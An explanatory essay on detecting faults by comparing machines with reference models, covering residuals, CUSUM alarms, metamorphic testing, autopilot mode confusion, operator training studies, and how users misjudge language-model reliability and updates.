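Suppose the engineer records the heater only while it stays at a setting of 2 and a temperature of 10. Leaving noise aside, every sample gives her the same equation, 10 = 10*a* + 2*b*. The true values, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, satisfy it, but so do *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.5. Both models predict that a setting of 3 will eventually bring the water to 15 degrees. But for the first minute after the change, the true model predicts 10.5 degrees and the other 12.5, so an alarm based on the wrong model would go off whenever someone turned the dial.

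*The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) calls data informative for identification if they determine the true system uniquely. For linear systems there is an exact test of whether an input will produce such data. The engineer writes the input sequence in a grid, called a Hankel matrix, in which each row starts one sample later than the row above. The input is persistently exciting of order three if the grid has three rows and none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A constant input fails, because all the rows are the same. A single pulse, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, passes:

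| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Willems' fundamental lemma, a result in control theory, applies to a linear system with *n* internal state variables, all of which the input can influence, when the measurements are free of noise. If the input is persistently exciting of order *n* + *d*, the record determines every possible stretch of behaviour *d* samples long. The heater has one state variable, and its equation links two successive samples, so order three is enough. With *m* inputs, the record needs at least (*n* + *d*)(*m* + 1) − 1 samples. For the heater this is five, the length of the pulse above.

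Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) proved the converse in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*. If an input is not persistently exciting of that order, it fails to reveal the behaviour of at least one system of this class. A weaker input may be enough for a particular system, but an engineer who must choose the whole input in advance cannot count on that. She must also assume a value for *n*, much as a tester must assume a limit on the number of hidden states. Real measurements contain noise, so in practice she needs longer records and larger changes of input.

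A model of behaviour need not describe the internals, because the lemma also lets the engineer make predictions from a record alone, without writing an equation or knowing that the box contains water. If the heater starts cold and receives the pulse, its five temperatures are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.45, again ignoring noise. In one step of this record, the water starts at 0, receives an input of 1 and rises to 0.5. In the next, it starts at 0.5, receives no input and falls to 0.45. Adding twice the first step to twenty times the second gives a start at 10, an input of 2 and a next temperature of 10, which is correct.

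### Relations between outputs

Sometimes people know how two outputs should be related without knowing the correct value of either. For example, doubling the heater's setting should double the temperature at which the water settles, whatever that temperature is. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, based a method of software testing on such relations. One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a faulty version correctly gives position 6 for the number 25. The tester then searches for the numbers on either side of 25, which are 18 and 40 and should be at positions 5 and 7. The program finds neither, because it skips an entry each time it moves to the upper half.

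The method is most useful when checking an answer directly would be impractical. For example, a tester may be unable to confirm that a program has found the shortest route from A to B through a large network of two-way roads, but can check that the program's route from B to A is the same length. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, had students write such relations for five Java programs into which a tool had inserted faults. A small number of varied relations detected faults about as well as a checker that had the right answers.

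Two wrong answers can still satisfy a relation. A heater that has lost 20 per cent of its power settles at 8 degrees on setting 2 and at 16 on setting 4, so it passes the doubling test. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) found the same weakness in 561,267 tests on three language models, the newest from 2024. The tests used 36 relations, for instance that a model should give the same answer when the question is paraphrased. On average, the models violated the relation in 18 per cent of tests. In about 27 per cent of all tests, the answers satisfied the relation even though the original answer was wrong. The relations caught only about a quarter of the wrong original answers.

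Cho and colleagues examined nearly a thousand violations by hand and judged about 62 per cent to be real errors. In one false alarm, the program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which changes the question. Randomness explains part of the rest. When they ran each failed test ten times in total, only 28 per cent failed every time.

Despite these errors, the failure rate can help to detect change. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) recommends running the same relations whenever the model, prompt or setting changes, and watching for drift in the rate. If the usual rate is 18 per cent and a tester runs 1,000 independent tests, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. A rise to 22 per cent would be a clear sign of change, even though many violations are false.

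### What the good regulator theorem proves

A reference model lets an operator check a machine. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) went further, claiming that nobody can control a system well without a model. They argued that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory".

They consider a system in state *S*, a regulator that responds with an action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. A regulator counts as optimal if it makes the outcome as uniform as possible, which they measure by the entropy

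*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*).

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it falls whenever probability shifts from a less likely outcome to a more likely one.

Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *a* and sometimes one that leads to outcome *b*. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always taking the action that leads to whichever of the two is more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce the same outcome every time the system is in a given state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator always takes the same one. Its action is then a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*), which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

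That is much less than most people mean by "model". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that *h* can be constant, so a device that does the same thing in every state can count as a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator never has to work anything out. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model has to make predictions that both represent parts of the target system and can be used by an agent to guide its behaviour.

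Others have tried to repair the theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. They acknowledge that these beliefs may be trivial, since even a doorstop holding a door open satisfies their theorem, with a single belief that never changes. Wentworth reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. If a regulator must store information before it knows which of many tasks it will face, and must store as little as possible, an optimal one must store the equivalent of a probability for each state of the system.

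The internal model principle, from control engineering, is more precise. It states that a controller can perfectly cancel a whole class of disturbances, and keep doing so when the system's parameters vary slightly, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that the principle applies fully only to linear systems. A steady draught on the water tank, for example, is a constant disturbance. The heater's controller can cancel it completely without a description of the tank, but it needs a part that adds up past errors and holds the total, because such a part can produce a constant signal.

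Agents that can handle many different tasks do seem to need more of a model. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct its environment approximately, if the agent can observe that environment fully. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. In both cases, an outsider can reconstruct the environment by querying the agent without looking inside it. However, Richens and colleagues note that their proof does not show how the agent uses this information, or whether it plans with it.

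An operator can have good control without a reference model. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by turning on the heating when the room is cold, without predicting anything. But an alarm for unexpected behaviour needs a prediction to compare the behaviour with, so the operator has to supply a model even if the controller doesn't contain one.

### Residuals and observers

For the heater, the residual is the measured temperature minus the temperature that the equation predicts from the previous minute:

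*r*(*k*+1) = *y*(*k*+1) − 0.9*y*(*k*) − 0.5*u*(*k*).

While the heater works properly, the residual equals the process noise, so it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the heater loses 20 per cent of its power, each unit of the setting adds 0.4 degrees instead of 0.5. At a setting of 2, the residual then averages −0.2, one standard deviation below its normal average.

The temperature alone can't distinguish this fault from a change of setting. It falls from 10 degrees to 8 over about half an hour after the fault, but it also falls to 8 if someone turns the dial down to 1.6. The residual averages −0.2 after the fault and zero after the change of setting, because its formula includes the input.

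Besides predicting one minute ahead, the engineer could also run the equation on its own from the start, using the heater's settings but never the measured temperatures. Schoukens and Ljung call this simulation and note that it is much harder to do well. If the water really keeps 91 per cent of its warmth instead of 90, it settles at 11.1 degrees. A simulation that uses 0.9 stays at 10 and is wrong by 1.1 degrees, while a one-minute prediction is wrong by only 0.11. But in a simulation the effect of a lasting fault builds up, so after the loss of power the gap between measured and simulated temperature grows from 0.2 to 2 degrees.

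An observer combines the two. It is a copy of the model that runs beside the machine and corrects itself by part of each error:

*ŷ*(*k*+1) = 0.9*ŷ*(*k*) + 0.5*u*(*k*) + *g*(*y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*)).

Here *ŷ* is the observer's estimate and *g* is the gain, which the engineer chooses. With *g* = 0 the observer is a simulation, and with *g* = 0.9 it predicts one minute ahead from the latest measurement. Engineers need observers most when they cannot measure the whole state. For example, if the heating element stores heat, an observer can estimate the element's temperature from the water's, and the operator can then predict how the water will respond.

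### Finding the part that failed

A single residual shows that something has changed, but several can help locate the change. Suppose the tank has two thermometers, A and B. The operator calculates one residual from A's readings, one from B's, and a third by subtracting B's reading from A's. The third needs no model of the heater.

| Change | Residual from A | Residual from B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
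| Heater loses power | low | low | normal |
| Thermometer A starts to read low | low | normal | low |
| Thermometer B starts to read low | normal | low | high |
| Tank loses heat faster | low | low | normal |

If thermometer A starts to read 2 degrees low, its own residual is 2 degrees below normal for one minute and then only 0.2 below, because each prediction starts from the previous faulty reading. The difference between A and B stays at −2, so it is better evidence of the fault. Noise can also keep one residual within its limits while another goes outside, which makes the pattern of residuals point to the wrong part.

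A weak heater and failed insulation give the same pattern, so the operator has to change the input to tell them apart. If the heater is weak, the residuals return to zero when he turns it off, because it no longer affects the temperature. If the insulation has failed, they stay below zero for as long as the water is warm. Varying the input also helps an engineer to build the model.

### Comparing two alarms

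The simplest alarm goes off when the residual is more than three standard deviations from zero, here 0.6 degrees. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the residual of a fault-free heater crosses this threshold about once in 370 samples. With one sample a minute, the operator gets about four of these false alarms a day. After the 20 per cent loss of power, the chance of crossing the threshold rises to only 2.3 per cent per sample. The average detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and its detection, is therefore about 44 samples, but in one case out of twenty it exceeds 130 samples.

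This alarm forgets each residual as soon as the next one arrives. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up instead. To detect a fall, the operator divides each residual by its standard deviation, reverses its sign, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total. If the total drops below zero, he resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when it passes 5. A second total, without the change of sign, detects a rise. Textbooks write the allowance as *k* = 0.5, where *k* no longer means the sample number, and the threshold as *h* = 5. Here is how the alarm might respond in the first nine minutes after the loss of power:

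| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (degrees) | −0.28 | −0.06 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.42 | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| Residual in standard deviations | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.8 | −2.1 | 0.2 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Running total | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

No residual comes near the three-sigma limit of 0.6 degrees, but the running total passes 5 in the ninth minute. When the heater is working normally, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. After the fault, the residuals average one standard deviation below zero and each adds about 0.5 to the total, which therefore takes about ten samples to reach 5.

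The next table compares the two types of alarm at two thresholds each. The last column shows what happens if the noise doubles to 0.4 degrees and the operator widens the limits in proportion, so that false alarms are no more frequent than before.

| Alarm | Samples between false alarms | Samples to detect the fault | The same with double the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit | 370 | 44 | 155 |
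| CUSUM, *h* = 5 | 465 | 10 | 38 |
| Four-sigma limit | 15,800 | 741 | 4,240 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 8.5 | 15,800 | 17 | 93 |

Unstable behaviour makes faults slower to detect. Doubling the noise makes both delays more than three times as long for a fault of the same size. The operator can shorten the CUSUM's delay somewhat by tuning it for a smaller shift. An allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8.4 reduce the delay from 38 samples to about 30, with about as many false alarms as before.

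Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms delays detection only a little with a CUSUM but a great deal with a simple limit. With a four-sigma limit, the operator gets a false alarm only every 11 days, but the weak heater goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. Operators can run a simple limit alongside the CUSUM to catch large, sudden faults sooner. If the heater fails completely, the residual drops by five standard deviations and a three-sigma limit nearly always catches it in the first minute, while a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 often takes until the second minute.

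A CUSUM also adds up errors in the reference model, so a more sensitive alarm needs a more accurate model. If the water really keeps 91 per cent of its warmth, the one-minute prediction is always about 0.11 degrees too low. That is just over half a standard deviation, enough to set off the CUSUM after about 30 samples even though nothing is wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm can have a low error rate and still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Suppose an operator divides the data into one-hour windows, and 1 window in 10,000 contains a fault. The alarm detects 99 per cent of faults and goes off in 1 per cent of the windows without one. In a million windows, it would go off in 99 of the 100 that contain a fault and in 9,999 of the 999,900 that do not, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

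| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, about 1 per cent. The one fault that raised no alarm is a missed detection. Detecting it too would hardly change the share of real alarms, because almost all the alarms come from windows without a fault. The operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent for half the alarms to be real.

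A second check can achieve this if its errors are independent of the first. If it has the same error rates and the operator acts only when both go off, the operator will respond to about 98 faults and 100 sound windows. But two checks are rarely this independent. If an open window cools the room, two alarms based on the same thermometer will probably both go off. When faults are so rare that most alarms are false, the people who respond may also start to ignore the alarms.

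### Faults that feedback and adaptation hide

In practice a controller usually adjusts the heater. Suppose it keeps raising the setting a little as long as the water is below 10 degrees. After the 20 per cent loss of power, it raises the setting from 2 to 2.5. The heater again adds 1 degree a minute, and the water returns to 10 degrees. An operator who watches only the temperature sees a brief dip and then normal readings.

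The fault still shows in the relation between input and output. At a setting of 2.5, a working heater would add 1.25 degrees a minute, so the residual now averages −0.25, slightly further from zero than it was without the controller. The setting is another clue, because it is 25 per cent higher than usual. To detect faults in a controlled machine, operators therefore need to record the controller's settings as well as the machine's output.

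If they don't, the fault may stay hidden until the controller reaches its limit. With a maximum setting of 3, the controller can compensate for the loss of a third of the heater's power. Just before that point, the temperature is still normal, but nothing is left in reserve for a cold night. Some controllers prevent even the initial dip in temperature. Conant and Ashby describe a cow standing in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin sense the cold, and its body produces extra heat before its brain temperature falls.

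Feedback also makes it harder to build the model. When a controller holds the water at 10 degrees, the temperature and setting hardly change, so the record is uninformative. The engineer has to vary the target temperature deliberately to learn how the heater responds.

Regularly updating the reference model can also hide a fault. Conant and Ashby note that a regulator needs a changing model if the system it regulates changes, and engineers often refit a model so that ordinary wear does not cause constant alarms. Suppose they refit the heater's model every week while the heater loses 1 per cent of its power a week. Between refits, the power loss shifts the residual by at most about 0.01 degrees, a twentieth of a standard deviation, and each refit removes that shift. After a year the heater has lost 41 per cent of its power without setting off an alarm.

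The remedy is to keep the original model as well, or to limit how far the fitted numbers may move. If the engineers had required the heater's coefficient to stay within 10 per cent of its original value of 0.5, they would have noticed the decline after eleven weeks. Neither remedy protects against an attacker who knows the model and forges readings that keep the residual normal.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

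When a machine has hundreds of sensors, or its output is text, engineers may train a neural network on normal data instead of writing an equation. The network predicts the next readings, or compresses and reconstructs the current ones, and the size of its error is the residual. The same calculations for thresholds and rare faults apply, as does Schoukens and Ljung's warning about using a nonlinear model outside the range of its data. If the network was trained only on summer data, a heater may look faulty when it first runs at full power in winter.

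Comparing texts requires a learned measure because two sentences can share no words and still mean the same thing. In their tests of language models, Cho and colleagues used a small network that scores how similar two texts are, and treated scores above 0.8 as a match. They chose this threshold on trial data to keep 75 per cent of the real violations, and accepted missing the rest. The network still caused many false alarms. On questions with free-form answers, 31 per cent of the false alarms occurred because it failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same. Terragni observes that such a score becomes part of the standard for judging the answers, so a tester has to measure its errors too.

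Published detection rates can also be misleading. Under a scoring rule called point adjustment, a detector gets credit for an entire fault if it flags any window in which the fault is present. If a fault lasts for 100 windows, a detector that flags 1 per cent of windows at random has a 63 per cent chance of getting full credit. Before relying on a published rate, an operator should find out how the evaluators counted detections, how long the faults lasted and how soon after the start of each fault the first alarm came.

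## Teaching operators what to expect

Many operators have no computed residual to look at, so they compare a machine's outputs with a mental model, which is their own expectation of how it will respond. Like an electronic alarm, they can raise false alarms and miss faults. Suppose the water heater also has a night mode, which lets the temperature fall from 10 degrees to 8. An operator who doesn't know about the night mode sees 8 degrees at midnight and reports a fault, although the heater is working correctly. On another night, the mode is off and the temperature falls to 8 degrees because the heater has lost 20 per cent of its power. An operator who knows about the night mode takes this for the night mode and does nothing.

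### Modes and surprises

A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine responds to an input. Mode confusion occurs when the machine is not in the mode its operator assumes. It is a common cause of automation surprises, in which an automated system behaves in a way its operator does not expect. An operator who knows the mode can still be surprised if she misunderstands what the machine does in it.

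In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute. The autopilot worked as designed, but it was in a mode in which the same setting produced a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit computers, explained in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) why mode errors had become harder to avoid. Older equipment changed mode only when somebody selected a new one. Newer autopilots also change mode by themselves, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or approaches a speed limit. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the current mode even if she remembers every button she has pressed.

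### Searching for surprises by computer

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed a way to find such traps before anybody flies the aircraft. An analyst describes the machine as a state machine, a set of states and rules for moving between them, much like Ashby's table, and describes a plausible mental model in the same way. A program then runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events. If they ever differ, the program prints the sequence that led to the difference.

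Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. The autopilot had several pitch modes, which determine how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a chosen rate, in air speed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen speed, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot could also arm a function called capture, which was supposed to end the climb at an altitude set on a dial. Close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a fourth pitch mode, altitude capture, to level the aircraft off smoothly, and at the same time disarmed the capture function.

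One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set the altitude dial, which armed capture, and chose a climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute. Soon after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to 4,000 feet a minute, which returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode with capture disarmed. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." In fact, capture had armed, but the autopilot had disarmed it when he changed the climb rate. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

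For the mental model, Rushby assumed that a pilot expects capture to stay on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, unless the pilot turns it off. The two descriptions agree if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when it is set to do so. The machine is set to level off if capture is armed or if the pitch mode is altitude capture. Rushby's program, Murφ, found this sequence in a quarter of a second:

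| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Set to level off? | Pilot expects it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | vertical speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | altitude capture | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | **no** | **yes** |

The third row is the dangerous one because the machine has changed and the pilot's next action will have a different effect, even though the last column still matches.

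Rushby's model can be searched exhaustively because it leaves out nearly all the details of flight. It has no speeds or heights, only the events of nearing the altitude and arriving at it. It even allows impossible sequences, such as arriving before coming near. These do no harm if the search finds no surprises, because the real aircraft can do only some of what the model allows. If the search finds a surprise that couldn't happen in the real aircraft, the analyst adds detail to the model to rule it out.

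The same search can test a repair. Leveson and Palmer, who had studied this autopilot by hand, suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft is level. Rushby made that change and found another divergence. If the pilot arms capture and then selects altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarms capture, while the pilot believes it is still on. He changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspends capture, and the program found a third problem. If the pilot presses the capture button again near the chosen altitude, to cancel the limit, the aircraft levels off anyway because it is already in altitude capture. Rushby finally made the button do nothing in that mode. The program then checked all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

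That last repair works only if the pilot knows that the button has no effect, because Rushby changed the mental model along with the machine. In *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification*, Feary (2007) used a program to detect five features likely to surprise users: buttons that sometimes have no effect, buttons whose effect depends on the mode, functions that a user arms now but that start later, functions that start by themselves, and displays that look the same for different behaviours. Feary then had 18 pilots use a simulated autopilot, paused it, and asked them what it would do next. The more of these features a question involved, the fewer pilots answered correctly. That comparison included only four autopilot questions, and the number of features predicted much less well whether pilots could complete a task.

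Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes forgets whether capture is armed, by adding an event that flips her belief at random. The model includes a light that is on whenever capture is armed. If the pilot looks at the light before every action, her belief matches the machine's state after every action. The proof assumes that she always looks and leaves out distraction and tiredness. Rushby accepts that his method covers only a small part of how people think, and he did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot. The method can therefore reveal a trap, but finding none does not guarantee that real pilots will never be surprised.

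### Whether operators need to know how the machine works

Trainers who want to correct an operator's mental model must decide what to teach. Most people use a telephone without knowing anything about exchanges, yet engineers often assume that operators of complicated equipment need to understand how it works.

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested whether knowing how a device works helps people learn to operate it. They used a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. Forty people learned ten procedures for making one of the lights flash. Two of the procedures were for normal operation and eight were for malfunctions. Before learning them, half the people were told that the panel fired the phasers of the starship in *Star Trek*, and that power flowed through an energy booster into two accumulators,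 either of which could feed the phasers. The other half learned the same procedures by rote.

| | With the account | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses a week later | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken where possible, a week later | 48% | 16% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

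The shortcuts were possible because Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some procedures inefficient. If the booster's light stayed off when the power came on, no component after it could work, so someone who knew the layout could stop at once. Learning the account took 19 minutes on average and saved about 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so it lengthened training overall but improved memory and efficiency afterwards.

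However, people who had learned the account were more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, wrongly concluding that the device could not work. The account also did not help with one malfunction, in which the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire. Most people in both groups tried the other accumulator, which was pointless because the light meant that the main one was working and the fault was in the phasers.

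In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves. The five who knew the account needed 7.4 actions on average to find a procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the other five started with a procedure that takes only five actions, but they needed 26 on average to find it. The difference disappeared with practice. By their third round of malfunctions, the people without the account needed about as many actions as the others had needed in their second.

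The account was fictional, since a laboratory computer operated the lights and there were no accumulators. It helped because it correctly predicted which lights would follow which actions. A false description of a system's internals can therefore help an operator, as long as it correctly predicts which outputs follow from which inputs within the operating envelope.

Experiments on simulated plants gave less encouraging results for teaching theory. Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, used a simulation called PLANT, in which people send fluid through tanks and valves while coping with failures. All four groups received minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, one also received operating procedures, one also received principles describing the plant's dynamics, and one received both. A written test confirmed that the groups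 had learned different things, but they did not differ in how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with procedures kept the plant steadier.

In *Diagnosis of Plant Failures from a Control Panel*, Shepherd, Marshall and colleagues (1977) compared three ways of preparing people to read a chemical plant's instruments. One group learned a simplified theory of how the plant worked, another learned rules for diagnosis, such as first narrowing the failure down to one part of the plant, and a third learned neither. After practice, all three groups diagnosed faults they had seen before about equally well. On new faults, the group taught rules did best, and the group taught theory did no better than the group taught neither. A later experiment with two simulated chemical plants partly favoured theory. Trainees given a technical account did better than those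 given rules of thumb on new faults of a familiar kind, but neither group could diagnose faults of an unfamiliar kind.

Kieras's *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* offers an explanation for most of these results. Knowing how a mechanism works helps when it lets a person work out the exact steps to take, and the system's general principles matter little. An operator can act directly on "the selector connects one accumulator to the phasers", but would have to solve an equation for the flow between tanks for the current levels while the plant was running. The diagnostic rules of 1977 had already turned knowledge of the plant into steps. The number of steps also matters, which may be why so few people saw that the second accumulator was useless.

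Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, concluded from the research of the time that operator training overemphasised theory. But procedures cover only the failures their writers foresaw. Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, recommends teaching knowledge together with the practical problems it applies to, instead of giving a block of lectures first. He also advises instructors to watch how a trainee reaches a diagnosis. A trainee who has memorised patterns of readings may score well on familiar faults, but only one who analyses the problem will cope with unfamiliar ones.

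### Predicting an AI model's answers

Users of a language model have no list of procedures to learn, and the model can accept almost any request. Some facts about the mechanism still help, since someone who knows that a chatbot has no internet access can infer that it will not have this morning's news. Knowing that it writes one token at a time is more like the theory in the plant experiments, because it does not help a user predict whether the model will read an invoice correctly. Most users therefore judge the model by the answers they have seen.

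Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They showed people how a model or person had answered one question, and asked whether this changed how well they expected it to do on another. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. People's generalisations were regular enough for a computer to predict, but the models' performance often did not match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people would choose to give it.

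A more accurate model can be less useful if its users trust it with too many questions. Suppose a strong model can answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and impresses its users so much that they give it all 100. A weak model fails often enough that its users give it only the 40 they think are safe, and it answers 38 correctly. If each right answer saves a minute and each wrong one wastes fifteen, the strong model's users lose an hour overall, while the weak model's users save eight minutes.

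Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a range of tasks easy enough that users could stop checking the answers. They tested successive models of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models failed more often on tasks that people considered hard, but none had a range of difficulty where errors were negligible, even among the easy tasks. Later versions declined fewer questions and answered some of those incorrectly instead. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

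Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and the particular mistakes soon become outdated. A model that can use a calculator, for instance, no longer needs to get an addition wrong. But people also misjudged somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o from 2024, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025). Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates improved when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's measured uncertainty.

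Experience does not always correct such beliefs. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers carried out 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random. They expected the tools to make them 24 per cent faster. The tools made them 19 per cent slower, yet afterwards they believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about those of late 2026. The misjudgement is understandable, because each programmer did a task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way, whereas Kieras and Bovair's trainees saw within seconds whether the light flashed.

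Newer models also give users fewer mistakes to learn from. A user who checks a model's answers soon discovers where it fails if one in ten is wrong, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, she may stop checking before she sees a mistake. Users cannot learn to predict some failures at all. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents released as late as 2026 could succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next.

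### Updates that break expectations

Once a user has learned where a model fails, an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no mistakes where the old one was right. Suppose a program reads 100 invoices a day, 80 typed and 20 handwritten. The old version gets every typed invoice right and every handwritten one wrong. The clerk has noticed this, so she accepts the typed ones unread and enters the handwritten ones herself. Her company can choose between two updates:

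| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed invoices right, of 80 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Handwritten invoices right, of 20 | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Compatibility with the old version | | 72/80 = 0.9 | 80/80 = 1 |
| Errors that reach the accounts | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Update A is the most accurate program, but it puts eight errors a day into the accounts, all on invoices that the clerk has good reason to trust. Update B causes none. If Update A's new errors all occur on invoices in foreign currency, the clerk can soon learn to check those and keep the errors out of the accounts. If they are scattered at random among the typed invoices, experience won't help her find them, and she has to read all 80.

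Bansal and colleagues found the same effect with real people, who had to decide when to accept a simulated AI system's advice. After people had learned where the system made mistakes, an update that raised its accuracy but added errors in cases where they trusted it made the human-AI team perform worse. An update without such errors made the team perform better.

Developers can train a model to avoid new errors. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise *L* + λ*D*, where *D* is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right. The number λ sets the weight of this extra penalty. A high value preserves more of what users have learned but may reduce accuracy. That trade-off is reasonable where users act on most answers without checking them, but less so for a new product whose users have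 not yet formed habits.

The score has two weaknesses for this purpose. It gives every case equal weight, so an update can score 0.99 and still introduce an error in the one kind of case where a mistake is disastrous. It also does not account for users having learned to correct the old program's errors. If the old program always left out the tax and the clerk adds it by hand, an update that includes the tax scores a perfect 1, but the clerk then adds the tax a second time.

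### Preparing people for a change

A useful announcement lists the cases in which the machine will behave differently. A clerk who learns only that accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 per cent has more reason to trust the machine on typed invoices, even if it now makes more errors on them. To draw up the list, the developer can run both versions on the same stored cases and record every difference, including corrected errors. Rushby suggests a similar comparison for machines with modes. An analyst could take the mental model of pilots who fly the Airbus A320, check it against the rules of the A340, and use the differences to plan the pilots' conversion training.

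Operators cannot prepare for a change that nobody tells them about. Boeing left a new automatic function out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual, and suppliers of online models sometimes alter them without notice. An announced change can also come too fast. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu at the same time. Many users objected, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Keeping the old version available for a while lets people compare the two on their own work before they depend on the new one.

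The release of GPT-5 also showed why users need to see the current mode. A router in ChatGPT sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length. The router was broken for part of the first day, and the answers seemed much less intelligent. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the failure and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Without that information, a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the better model has become worse or was not used.

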